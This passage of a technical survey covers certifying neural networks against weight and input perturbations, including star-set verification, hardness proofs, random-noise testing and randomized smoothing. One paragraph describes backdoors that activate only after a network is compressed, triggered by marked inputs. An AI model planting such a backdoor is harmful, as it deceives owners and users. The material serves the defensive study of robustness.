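Evans and Tanner tested the single-layer formula on a five-layer network that sorts points in the plane into four classes. Its neurons use a leaky ReLU, which scales negative values by a small factor instead of setting them to zero, so it is invertible. They used the formula to compute a weight change for one input, then trained one layer at a time to change the network's answer while penalising the size of the weight change.

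| Layer changed | Formula | Smallest trained change that altered the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.566 |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.654 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.264 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.112 |

In the last two layers, the change found by training was within 7% of the formula's value. In the second layer, it was more than three times that value, but the test used only three penalty strengths, and a finer search might have found a smaller change. No successful change was smaller than the formula's value. The theorem doesn't guarantee this outside the last layer, because the formula assumes a tie at the midpoint.

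They also trained a ten-layer network without activation functions, with 32 neurons in each hidden layer, and then retrained it to change one training point's class. The total change was smaller when they retrained more layers. The Lipschitz bound stayed below every measured change and followed the same trend from layer to layer. In the worst case this bound weakens exponentially with depth, but here it remained fairly close to the measured changes.

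Evans and Tanner tested a trained 18-layer image network on one CIFAR-10 image while removing a growing share of the weights. The score gap was 2.55 and the estimated L was about 564, so the bound covers changes up to a size of 0.0032. Removing 10% of the weights stayed within this limit. The network's answer was unchanged with 16% removed, a change of size 0.073, but switched at 17%, a change of size 0.091. The answer therefore changed at between 23 and 29 times the limit. That ratio doesn't measure how loose the bound is, because removing these weights is not the most harmful change of its size. Evans and Tanner call the 10% threshold provable, but the threshold is only an estimate because they estimated L from the derivative at the trained weights.

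Bounds on weight changes can be applied to backdoors that stay hidden until someone compresses the network. An attacker trains the network to behave normally at full precision and to misclassify marked inputs after compression. A bound can show that mild compression changes the weights too little to activate the backdoor on a given input. But an owner who doesn't know what the marked inputs look like can compute the bound only for ordinary inputs.

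The language model Phi-2 violates the assumptions of the exact formula, so Evans and Tanner replaced the later layers with a local linear approximation. They estimated how far the rank of the model's weight matrices (the number of linearly independent rows) could fall without changing the output on the tested samples. The rank could fall from 2,560 to about 1,900 under the linear approximation, and to about 2,100 under the more conservative Lipschitz bound. They describe the estimate of 1,900 as a sensitivity analysis, not a formal certificate.

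### Passing intervals through the layers

Tracking the range of values that each neuron may take can also give a certificate. If every first-layer weight in the small network moves by up to ε, each middle value at the input (2, 1) moves by up to 3ε, because the input values add up to 3. A's score is then at least 3 − 3ε and B's is at most 2 + 6ε, so the gap is at least 1 − 9ε and the answer is safe for every ε below 0.111. This bound is exact because the two middle neurons have separate weights and can both take their worst values at once.

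If the last layer's weights may also move by up to ε, including the two that are zero, the same calculation gives a gap of at least

1 − 17ε − 6ε²,

which is positive up to ε = 0.0577. The true limit is 1/17, or 0.0588. The intervals fall slightly short because they let the first middle value be low when it enters A's score and high when it enters B's. In a deep network, such impossible combinations accumulate from layer to layer.

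*Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) reduces this loss for changes in a single layer. Instead of a range, the method bounds each score above and below by linear functions of the changed weights. A ReLU prevents this only when its total may be either positive or negative. If the total y can lie anywhere from −1 to 3, the ReLU's output lies between the lines 0.75y and 0.75(y + 1). Replacing each such ReLU with its two lines gives linear bounds on the final scores, and the extreme values of these bounds have a closed formula.

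The certificate holds if the lowest possible score of the winning class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. Widening the permitted range can only make the bounds worse, so a bisection search finds the largest ε that this method can certify. When two layers change, Weng and colleagues use linear bounds up to the second changed layer and intervals from there on. (Their printed lower bound for this case has a plus sign where a valid bound needs a minus.)

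They computed certificates for fully connected networks with ten layers and compared them with the changes made by an existing attack. The attack alters the weights of one layer so that the network misclassifies chosen images, and is designed to preserve the network's other answers. The numbers below are the largest change to any single weight.

| Layer changed | Certified, digits | Attack, digits | Certified, CIFAR-10 | Attack, CIFAR-10 |
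|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 0.000004 | 0.036 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 0.00005 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 0.0007 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.15 |

On the digits, the attack's change to the weights is about 9 times the certified size in layer 10, the last layer, and 21,000 times in layer 7. In layer 10 the method is exact for a single image, because no ReLU follows and each score has its own row of weights. The gap there must have other causes, such as the attack also being designed to preserve other answers. In layer 7, the smallest harmful change could be anywhere between the certified size and the attack's size, a range of four orders of magnitude.

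Weng and colleagues conclude that earlier layers are more vulnerable, because both the attack size and the certificates get smaller towards them. But the attack size falls by less than half between layers 10 and 7 on the digits, and they attribute the decline in the certificates to looser bounds. Evans and Tanner found the opposite order in their five-layer network, where the first layer needed the largest change, and in Phi-2, where later layers were more sensitive. The two groups also measured the size of a change differently. Limiting the change in each weight allows a larger Euclidean change in a layer with more weights, so the ranking of layers can depend on the measure.

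*Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) bounds how much a limited weight change can reduce the score gap. The bound multiplies the norms of the layers after the changed one, so it has the same weakness as the product bound for input changes.

### Star sets

Zubair, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ModelStar*, retain more information about how neurons vary together. They describe the possible outputs of a layer by a star set, which consists of all points

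c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

where c is a centre, the v's are fixed directions, and the coefficients α satisfy a list of linear inequalities. If a layer has input x, weights W and bias b, and one perturbation adds α₁M₁ to the weights, the output is Wx + b + α₁M₁x. This is already a star set, with centre Wx + b and direction M₁x. Further perturbations add further directions. For the first layer that changes, the star set contains exactly the possible outputs and nothing else.

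The matrix M₁ records which weights a perturbation affects. One perturbation may affect several weights at once, such as a whole row, and different perturbations may affect different sets of weights. According to VeriVITAL's software documentation, *Weight Perturbation Verification (ModelStar)*, this makes it possible to model many patterns of hardware error.

Later layers with fixed weights multiply the centre and the directions but leave the coefficients unchanged. A ReLU whose input could be positive or negative needs an approximation, which adds new coefficients and inequalities. Because the layers share coefficients, a neuron has the same value in every class score, whereas intervals allow it to be low in one score and high in another. For each rival class, a linear program (an optimisation with linear constraints) checks whether any permitted coefficients let its score match or exceed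 that of the predicted class. If none do, the prediction is certified; otherwise, the cause may be a real failure or the approximation.

If the weights in a layer vary independently, each one has its own direction, so a layer with 256 inputs and 256 neurons has 65,536 directions. Zubair and colleagues replace these with a box that has at most one direction per neuron, or 256 in this example. In a fully connected layer, this loses no precision because each weight feeds only one neuron. In a convolutional layer, the same weight acts at many positions in the image, so the box includes outputs that no weight change can produce. When more than one layer changes, the coefficients of different layers multiply each other, so a star set can no longer describe the result exactly.

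Zubair and colleagues certified up to 60% more images than earlier methods did. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested ModelStar, which is now part of the verification toolbox *NNV3*, on a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 1,024, 512, 256, 256 and 256 neurons. Every weight in one layer could change independently by between 0.05% and 0.4% of the layer's weight range, the difference between its largest and smallest weight. When the weights in the fourth layer could change by 0.2%, ModelStar certified 69 of 100 test images and the method of Weng and colleagues certified 13. The status of the images that each method did not certify is unknown.

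A change of 0.2% corresponds to the rounding error from storing each weight in 8 bits. But an 8-bit version of the network rounds every layer, and these certificates cover rounding in only one. Tumlin and colleagues note that running times rise substantially when a wide layer or several layers change, because the star set gains directions and the linear programs grow. Their full set of evaluations, which includes this test and many others, takes several hours on a computer with 24 processor cores and 64 GB of memory.

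*Star based Reachability Analysis of Interval Neural Networks*, by Bondalakunta and Prabhakar, presents a related method for networks whose weights are all intervals. This method also computes a region that encloses the true outputs, rather than computing the exact set.

### Exact answers and the theory of the reals

All these methods may fail to reach a conclusion, whereas a complete verifier always either proves safety or finds a failure. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studied how hard complete verification is when the weights are uncertain. Given a permitted range for each stored weight, a set of inputs and a set of outputs that count as failures, the problem is to decide whether any permitted combination of weights and input produces a failure.

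Wurm proves that this weight-fault problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals, whose basic problem is to decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. "Complete" means that a computer can efficiently translate either problem into the other, so an efficient method for one would give an efficient method for the other.

With fixed weights, a network multiplies unknown inputs by known numbers. Once someone has guessed which ReLUs are active, the remaining conditions are linear and easy to check. The search for a failing input is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If the weights are also unknown, a weight in one layer multiplies a value that depends on weights in earlier layers, so the conditions become polynomial.

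A small example needs no ReLU. Let the input be 1, so that two weights p and r produce the values p and r. A third weight q is used in two places, producing q from the input and qp from the value p. Define a failure as an output with q = r, qp = 1 and p = 2r. These conditions require pr = 1 and p = 2r. If all three weights range from 0.5 to 2, exactly one combination causes a failure, and it has p = √2, which has no finite decimal expansion. A verifier therefore can't simply guess the faulty weights and check them, as it could for a problem in NP. Wurm's proof builds arbitrary systems of equations from pieces like these.

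The problem stays complete even when every range shrinks as any fixed power of the number of weights, and even when every neuron outputs its weighted total. The usual verification questions for such linear networks have efficient algorithms when the weights are fixed. The proof also holds the input fixed, so the hardness comes entirely from varying the weights.

Many complete verifiers translate a ReLU network into a mixed-integer linear program, in which all constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Wurm's theorem implies that no such efficient translation exists for weight faults unless the existential theory of the reals is no harder than NP, which most researchers doubt. This limit does not apply to methods such as ModelStar, because they may return "unknown". It also does not apply to changes in a single layer at a fixed input, because that layer's output is linear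 in its weights and all later layers have fixed weights.

Wurm leaves two practical cases open. His construction uses some weights in two places, as q is above. Convolutional layers reuse weights in this way, but fully connected layers don't, and he doesn't know how hard the problem is when every weight is used only once and has its own range. He also leaves open the case of a single faulty weight, which includes many memory faults. The construction depends on exact equalities, so it doesn't show how hard the problem is for a verifier that is allowed to err when the outputs come within a small tolerance of failure.

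### Random noise does not make exact verification easy

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that random noise in the weights and biases does not, in general, guarantee that verification becomes easy. Noise might have helped because hard problems of this kind often depend on precisely chosen numbers, and small random changes could destroy the structure that makes them hard. In the paper's setting, an adversary designs a network, and then independent Gaussian noise changes every weight and bias. The verifier receives the noisy network and has to decide whether its output stays below a threshold for every input in a box. Unlike in Wurm's problem, the verifier knows the noisy weights and only the input varies.

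The theorem states that no verifier that is always right can handle every network the adversary might design in average time polynomial in the size of the network, the number of digits in its weights and the inverse of the noise level. The proof assumes that randomised algorithms can't solve all NP problems efficiently, which most researchers believe. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer, original weights between −1 and 1, and noise of standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005.

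The proof translates a logical formula with k clauses into a network with four ReLUs per clause, plus one more for a technical purpose. The network's largest output is (k − v)/3, where v is the smallest possible number of violated clauses. It is known to be NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied together from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. The largest output is k/3 for the first kind and at most 0.3k for the second, so a threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of k/60, or about 0.017k, on either side.

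The noise is very unlikely to exceed this margin. Soltanalian adds up the most that each perturbed weight can contribute to the output, without relying on cancellation, and this total averages at most about 0.009k. Because the margin and the noise both grow in proportion to k, the noise changes the correct answer with probability at most exp(−k/8). A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore solve the formulas with a small chance of error. If the margin stayed constant while the network grew, the accumulated noise could exceed it and the proof would fail.

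Neither theorem implies that ordinary trained networks are hard to verify. Both build networks out of equations or formulas, and there is no evident reason why training would produce such networks. Soltanalian explicitly makes no claim about typical trained networks and says that noise may still help a particular verifier. The theorems concern how long a computer needs to decide whether a network is stable under weight changes, not how often networks are unstable, so they also don't show that trained networks are unstable. A network with a wide score gap may be easy to certify even with loose bounds.

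## Testing and certifying classifiers with random noise

Proving that a network is stable can take too long, but running it on noisy copies of an image is quick and requires no access to the weights. A tester can run thousands of copies and count how often the answer changes. The flat-boundary theorem implies that usually none of these runs will change the answer, even when an adversarial change much smaller than the noise would. Sutton and colleagues tested this prediction on trained image networks and used it to criticise methods that compute certificates from noise.

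### Two thousand random changes per image

For CIFAR-10, Sutton and colleagues trained 45 small networks, one for each pair of the ten classes, so each network chose between two classes, such as aeroplane and cat. Each had six convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and about 1.3 million weights. They also trained slightly smaller networks on pairs of classes from Fashion MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and from a German collection of traffic signs. For ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, they used 20,480 images and two pretrained networks, ResNet50 and VGG19.

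For each correctly classified image, Sutton and colleagues computed one gradient to find the direction in which the loss rises fastest. They then tried steps of 256 evenly spaced lengths from 0 to 5 in that direction, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. If any step changed the classifier's answer, they counted the image as open to attack and recorded the shortest such step as its measured distance to the decision boundary.

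They then applied 2,000 random changes to every image that was open to attack. They drew the changes uniformly from a ball with a radius of 1, 2, 5 or 10 times the image's measured distance. An image failed at a given radius if at least one of the 2,000 changes altered the network's answer. The table gives the results for images outside the training set. Its last three columns are shares of the images open to attack.

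| Images | Pixel values per image | Accuracy | Open to attack | Failed at 2 times | Failed at 5 times | Failed at 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 95.80% | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion MNIST | 784 | 99.4% | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 98.51% | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 70.8% | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
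| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 66.52% | 97.07% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

The figures in the first three rows are medians over a few pairs of neighbouring classes, nine pairs for CIFAR-10, and they hide a wide spread. Among those nine pairs, the share that failed at 10 times ranges from 6.4% to 45.1%. Over all 45 pairs it ranges from 4.7% for deer and horses to 58.8% for dogs and trucks, with a median of 29%. The share open to attack averages 89.8% over the 45 pairs. (Sutton and colleagues print 79.48%, which does not match their own table.)

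The network may still give the same answer for a failed image under nearly all of the random changes. For one picture of a cat, the attack needed a change of length 1.94 to alter the answer. At ten times that length, random noise altered some pixel values by more than their full range of 0 to 1, but only 83 of the 2,000 changes (4.15%) led the network to answer "aeroplane". For a picture of an aeroplane with a measured distance of 0.39, only 4 of the 2,000 changes (0.2%) altered the answer. A tester who tried one random change on each picture would almost certainly have missed both errors.

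### More failures than a flat boundary allows

As the theorem predicts, random noise has to be several times longer than an adversarial change before it does much harm, but failures were far more common than the theorem predicts. In 3,072 dimensions, noise ten times as long as the distance to a flat boundary crosses it with probability 1.4 in 10⁸ per draw. With 2,000 draws per image, about 0.003% of images should fail, but about 40% did. At five times the distance, the theorem predicts practically no failures, but 2.57% of images failed.

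One explanation is that the measured distances are too long. Sutton and colleagues describe them as upper limits, because the attack tries only one direction. The following calculation is not from a published source. If the boundary is flat and that direction is 60 degrees away from the shortest path, the measured distance is twice the true one. Noise of 10 times the measured distance is then 20 times the true distance, and the flat-boundary bound on the chance that a draw changes the answer rises from 1 in 10⁷ to about 1% (the exact chance is 0.28%). With 2,000 draws, almost every such image would fail.

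The same arithmetic shows how large an error in the measured distance could explain each failure rate. An image has an even chance of failing at 10 times the measured distance if that distance is 1.6 times too long, at 5 times if it is 3.3 times too long, and at 2 times if it is about 8 times too long. The failure rate is highest at 10 times and lowest at 2 times, as it would be if the search often made moderate errors and rarely made large ones.

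Some of the measured distances are certainly too long. A few images (0.26% of the test images for birds and cats) failed even at the measured distance, which is impossible if no shorter change alters the answer. The tested lengths are about 0.02 apart, which probably contributes to the error. An image only 0.001 from the boundary would get a measured distance of about 0.02, which is 20 times too long.

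Curvature could also explain the failures. Suppose the boundary bends around the image like part of a sphere of radius R. Random noise of length δ moves the image almost entirely sideways, which brings it closer to the boundary by about δ²/(2R). If the boundary starts at distance ε and δ is 10ε, a radius of 50ε is enough to close the gap, and the noise would change the answer about half the time. A radius of 50ε is a gentle bend, but the boundary has to bend this way in most of the 3,072 directions, since noise has only a small component along any few of them. Several flat faces around the image would have a weaker effect. Even if 3,072 faces met at a corner, all at the measured distance from the image, noise 10 times as long as that distance would make only about 8% of images fail.

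The experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations. Repeating them with a stronger attack would help, because any remaining failures would have to come mostly from curvature.

On ImageNet, the failure rates at 10 times are much lower than for the small images. Sutton and colleagues suggest that the higher dimension may be the reason, as their theorems predict, but the ImageNet networks also differ in architecture, training and number of classes. The rates are still far above the prediction for a flat boundary, which is below 1 in 10³²⁸ per draw. Overestimated distances could fully explain this gap with flat boundaries only if the distances for the images that failed were about 11 times too long. The curvature needed to explain the failures does not depend on the dimension, so a gentle bend around a small share of the images would be enough.

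### Training with added noise

If random noise rarely reveals an adversarial change, training on noisy images may not protect against such changes either. Sutton and colleagues tested this on the nine neighbouring pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. They added fresh noise to every image each time the network received it during training, then tested without noise. The noise for each pixel value was uniform between −a and a. The table averages their published results on test images over the nine pairs.

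| Noise range a | Typical change per pixel value | Accuracy | Open to attack | Average measured distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no noise | 0 | 93% | 90% | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 92% | 94% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 89% | 93% | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 0.58 | 84% | 90% | 1.01 |

Noise sampled from a ball, with about the same total length, gave similar results. Sutton and colleagues conclude that adding noise in training has little effect on the share of images vulnerable to attack and greatly reduces accuracy. The longer distances in the last row may not be an improvement, because a less accurate network misclassifies many of the images nearest to its boundary before any attack, and the average leaves those images out.

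The drop from 0.91 to 0.51 under weak noise is harder to interpret. The noise may have brought the boundary closer to the images, or it may have made the gradient a better guide to the nearest error, so that the measured distance fell towards an unchanged true distance. The share of images open to attack is also a coarse measure, since it counts every change of length up to 5. Raising every distance from 0.5 to 4 would leave it the same.

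A different experiment found a large benefit from training with noise. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) used an artificial visual task with a known decision boundary and enough training data to approximate an infinite supply. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Restricting the attacks to inputs that the task could produce reduced the number of adversarial errors by 90%. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect, and most of the remaining errors lay close to the true boundary, where the images are also hard for people.

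The two results are compatible. Each CIFAR-10 network had only 10,000 training images, so noise strong enough to fill the space between them also hid the images' content. With an almost unlimited supply of images, a network can learn to classify noisy inputs without losing as much information about clean ones. The difference in data plausibly explains the different outcomes, but the tasks and the definitions of an adversarial error also differ.

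### Error under noise and distance to an error

The failure counts above depend on the attack, because the distances it measures set the length of the noise. A tester can avoid this dependence by choosing one noise level for all images and recording the error rate. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) linked this error rate to the distance between inputs and errors.

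The link follows from a classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation s on every pixel value leads to an error with probability q, where q is below one half. Then at least half of the noisy copies lie within

−s Φ⁻¹(q)

of an error, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian probability Φ used earlier. A flat boundary gives exactly this distance, and every other shape of the error region with the same q brings the errors closer to the typical noisy copy.

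For a CIFAR-10 image with s = 0.1, the noise has a total length of about 5.5. If the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of an error. Lowering the error rate to one in a million only raises this limit to 0.48. A network can therefore be very accurate in noise and still have an error near most noisy copies. The inequality applies to the noisy copies, so the clean image may be farther from any error.

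The 2019 work also measured the error rate around each CIFAR-10 test image, using networks trained on noisy images. Most test images still had many errors around them, so a few difficult images could not account for the overall error rate.

More recent work has made the error rate itself the measure of quality. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, define "tower robustness" as the probability that a network is right on a random input after a random change of limited size. They estimate it in two steps. For each test image, a statistical test decides whether at most a share κ of the random changes causes an error, with a probability α of wrongly passing the image. If a share P of the images passes, tower robustness is at least

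(1 − κ)(P − α)/(1 + α).

(A sign error in the derivation makes this bound looser than necessary, but it remains valid. The denominator could be 1 − α.)

At the default values of κ = α = 0.1, the bound cannot exceed 74% even when every image passes. Stricter settings allow higher guarantees but need more draws. At κ = α = 0.01, an image passes only after 459 draws without an error.

Mu and Lim compared six training methods on 10,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the random changes altered each pixel value by at most 8/255. A method that trains on the most harmful part of a sample of random changes achieved the highest guarantee, above 90.6%. Adversarial training with projected gradient descent came second, at slightly above 80%. A method designed for proofs against every possible change had some of the lowest guarantees. Methods can therefore rank differently by tower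 robustness than by resistance to attack.

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, measure how error grows with noise. For classifiers they use the Brier score, which compares the network's class probabilities with the correct answer and so can detect a loss of certainty before any answer changes. For each noise level, they find the 95th percentile of the average score across noisy trials. They test small networks on medical data and on 1,000 handwritten digits, raising the noise from zero to one standard deviation of each input value in steps of 0.01. They then fit a standard growth curve to the results to identify a range of noise levels where the error rises slowly. Like tower robustness, this measure averages over a data set, so one badly unstable input hardly affects it.

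### A certificate from a vote

Randomised smoothing uses noise to build a new classifier, which takes a vote of the old classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the input. The new classifier's stability follows from the old one's error rate. Earlier work by other researchers had proved guarantees for this method, but they were looser than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best guarantee possible from the votes alone.

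The method works with any classifier f. To classify an input x, it makes many copies of x, adds independent Gaussian noise with a chosen standard deviation s to every value of each copy, and runs f on all of them. It then returns the class that f predicts most often. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that would win this vote with infinitely many copies.

To certify the answer, the owner needs a lower limit on p, the probability that f returns the winning class on a noisy copy. A sample of votes gives such a limit at a chosen level of confidence. If p is above one half, the answer of g cannot change under any perturbation with a Euclidean length below

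s Φ⁻¹(p).

For s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

The proof looks for the worst classifier f that is consistent with the votes. Suppose an attacker shifts x by a vector d. The cloud of noisy copies moves by d as well, and the share of votes for the winning class falls. Among all classifiers that give this class a share p at x, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary perpendicular to d, at distance s Φ⁻¹(p) from x. Its share after the shift is

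Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖d‖/s ).

In the example, the winner's share starts at 99%. It stays at or above 91% after a shift of length 0.5 and at or above 63% after a shift of 1.0, and it cannot fall to 50% until the shift reaches 1.16. These bounds hold for every classifier with the same votes at x. The proof assumes nothing about the architecture of f, so it applies to networks far too large for verification methods that go through every layer.

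The worst case in the proof is a flat boundary. If f has two classes and a flat boundary, f and g are the same classifier, and the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. In the two-input network from the first section, the boundary near (2, 1) is flat and lies 0.316 from that point. With s = 0.2, noisy copies of the point are classified as A with probability 94.3%, so the certified radius is 0.2 × Φ⁻¹(0.943), which is also 0.316. The radius is a little smaller when p is estimated from a finite sample. If 943 of 1,000 copies are classified as A, the lower limit on p at 99.9% confidence is about 91.7%, which certifies a radius of about 0.28.

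When there are more than two classes, the votes for the runner-up matter too. If its probability is at most r, the certified radius is

(s/2)( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(r) ).

Suppose the winner has 60% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%. With s = 0.5, this formula gives 0.38, while the simpler one gives 0.13.

Sampling adds a small chance of error that ordinary certificates do not have. At 99.9% confidence, up to about one certificate in a thousand may rest on a misleading sample. The owner also cannot compute g exactly and has to approximate it with a vote, which requires many runs of the network for each input.

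### How many draws a certificate needs

Sutton and colleagues argue that methods based on random noise need a number of draws that grows exponentially with the dimension, because so few random changes cross a nearby flat boundary. They conclude that such methods cannot detect or prevent adversarial changes with a reasonable number of draws, and cite Cohen and colleagues among their examples. Sutton (2024) also presented that work in a talk in Prague, *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?*, after describing the limits of random testing.

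The argument is sound for testing the original classifier f with noise of a fixed total length. Smoothing differs in three ways. It certifies the voting classifier g, which Cohen and colleagues explicitly describe as a new classifier. It does not have to find a failure, because a long run of votes without one proves that p is high. Finally, its noise has a fixed size per pixel value, and the chance that such noise crosses a flat boundary does not depend on the dimension.

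The data of Sutton and colleagues provide an example. Their noise around the cat had a length of 19.4, or about 0.35 per pixel value, which in 3,072 dimensions is almost the same as Gaussian noise with s = 0.35. There were 83 failures in 2,000 draws, so the lower limit on p at 99.9% confidence is about 94.3%. A classifier that votes at this noise level would have a certified radius of about 0.55 around the cat. For the aeroplane, the noise was about 0.07 per pixel value, and the 4 failures in 2,000 draws give a radius of about 0.17. Both radii are calculated here from the published counts. Two thousand draws were enough in both cases, but a real application would have to use the same s for every image.

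The number of draws needed to certify a radius grows exponentially with the square of the ratio of the radius to s. If all of 100,000 copies vote for the same class, the lower limit on p at 99.9% confidence is 0.99993. With s = 0.5, this certifies a radius of 1.9, the largest that 100,000 draws can certify. A million unanimous draws raise the radius to only 2.2, and a radius of 3 would take about seven billion. The owner can certify a larger radius with fewer draws by choosing a larger s, if f still recognises the images under that much noise.

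The objection still applies to anyone who certifies g and then uses f. f and g can give different answers at the same image, and f can have an adversarial change of length 0.1 where g has a certified radius of 1.9, because a few wrong votes close to the image barely affect the majority. The experiments on training with noise also do not establish how useful smoothing is, because Sutton and colleagues attacked the noise-trained networks directly, without a vote.

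### Accuracy and the number of pixels

A certificate is only useful if the majority vote is usually right, and noise makes images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues measured the resulting loss of accuracy on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which g gives the right answer with a certified radius at least as large as the stated radius. For each radius, the table uses the noise level that gave the best result.

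| Noise level s | Accuracy without an attack | Certified radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

Raising the noise level from 0.25 to 1.00 lowers accuracy on clean images by 23 percentage points. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, so even 12% is far above chance, though too low for most uses. These results were still notable in 2019 because no other certified method had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs.

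The certified changes are small. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a change of length 1.0 can alter one pixel value by 255, a thousand values by 8 each, or all 150,528 values by about 0.66 each. Changing every value by 1 takes a length of 1.52. According to the table, certified accuracy at that length is between 19% and 37%.

This method cannot certify larger limits per pixel value. Cohen and colleagues prove that the votes under Gaussian noise certify a Euclidean ball and nothing outside it. To cover every change of up to t per pixel value, the ball must have a radius of t√n. For t = 8/255, the limit that Mu and Lim used on CIFAR-10, this radius is 1.7 for CIFAR-10 images and 12.2 for the ImageNet photographs. With 100,000 unanimous draws, a radius of 12.2 requires s of at least 3.2, more than three times the range of a pixel value. Accuracy had already fallen to 44% at s = 1.

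*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) mentions a line of work with negative results on smoothing and describes attempts to get around the method's limits. Some researchers use other noise distributions, including ones with more noise in some directions than in others, to certify regions that are not round. Others combine adversarial training with training on noise, which increased the certified radii. Still others choose s to maximize the radius. Choosing s separately for each input requires an additional proof, because the theorem compares votes at x and at the shifted input under the same s.

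High resolution is less of an obstacle than the factor √n suggests. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images of the same scene remain recognisable under more noise per pixel. Shrinking a photograph from 224 by 224 pixels to 56 by 56 averages 16 pixels into one and reduces the noise to a quarter. If a network can recognise the small version at s = 0.25, a network for the large version could in principle work at s = 1 and certify a radius four times as large. The certified radius then grows in proportion to √n, so the certified change per pixel value stays the same. This holds only when the extra pixels add no detail needed for classification. Two classes that differ only in fine texture may become indistinguishable at the higher noise level.

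## Experiments that add noise to weights, remove them or round them

Random noise can also disturb the weights while the input stays fixed. The certificates for weight changes cover one input at a time and become loose in deep networks. Several groups have instead changed the weights of trained classifiers and then measured their accuracy.

### The scale of weight noise

A noise level for weights means little without the size of the weights. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 is 1% of a typical weight of 5 but five times a typical weight of 0.01. Weight sizes can also differ between networks that give identical answers. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every score unchanged. But noise of a fixed size then has a tenth of its previous effect in the first of these layers and ten times its previous effect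 in the second.

Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, therefore scale the noise to the largest weight in each filter, the group of weights that produces one output channel of a convolutional layer. At a noise level of 5%, every weight receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5% of the largest weight in its filter. (Their printed formula scales the variance instead. Only scaling the standard deviation gives the property they want, that enlarging all the weights does not reduce the effect of the noise.)

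Most weights are much smaller than the largest one. In a filter of 576 weights with a bell-shaped distribution, the largest is typically about 3.2 times the standard deviation, so noise equal to 5% of the largest weight is about 16% of a typical weight.

### Accuracy under random noise

Jacobson and colleagues tested an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained three copies of the network and drew the noise ten times. Average test accuracy fell from 79.3% without noise to 77.2% at a noise level of 2%, 72.0% at 3%, 56.2% at 5% and 47.1% at 7%. At the 7% level, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 2.5 percentage points between noise draws and 3.6 points between trained copies.

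These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Jacobson and colleagues kept the version of each network from the stage of training with the highest accuracy on the noisy test set. Under ordinary training, accuracy at the 5% noise level peaked early and then declined, while accuracy without noise kept improving. Someone who trains to the end and checks only accuracy without noise would get a more fragile network.

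Robustness to weight noise also depends on how similar the classes are. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 neurons to distinguish two kinds of image, with 100 trainings for each main experiment. For handwritten digits, the easy task was to separate 0 from 7 and the hard one to separate 7 from 9. Accuracy exceeded 98% on both before any change. When they added uniform noise to all the weights, the network for the easy task kept its accuracy under much more noise than the one for the hard task.

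They also disturbed only the smallest weights, multiplying each by a random number between −a and a. When they did this to the smallest 30% of weights, accuracy on both tasks fell as a increased, and when they did it to the smallest 90%, accuracy fell rapidly.

This noise is severe even for small a, because half of the affected weights change sign for any a above zero, and setting a to zero deletes them all. The two experiments also change the weights by very different amounts. If the weights have a bell-shaped distribution, the smallest 30% contribute only 1.5% of the sum of squared weights, while the smallest 90% contribute 56%. At a = 1, the changes have Euclidean lengths of about 14% and 86% of the length of the whole list of weights. The faster decline at 90% may therefore reflect the size of the change as much as the importance of the weights.

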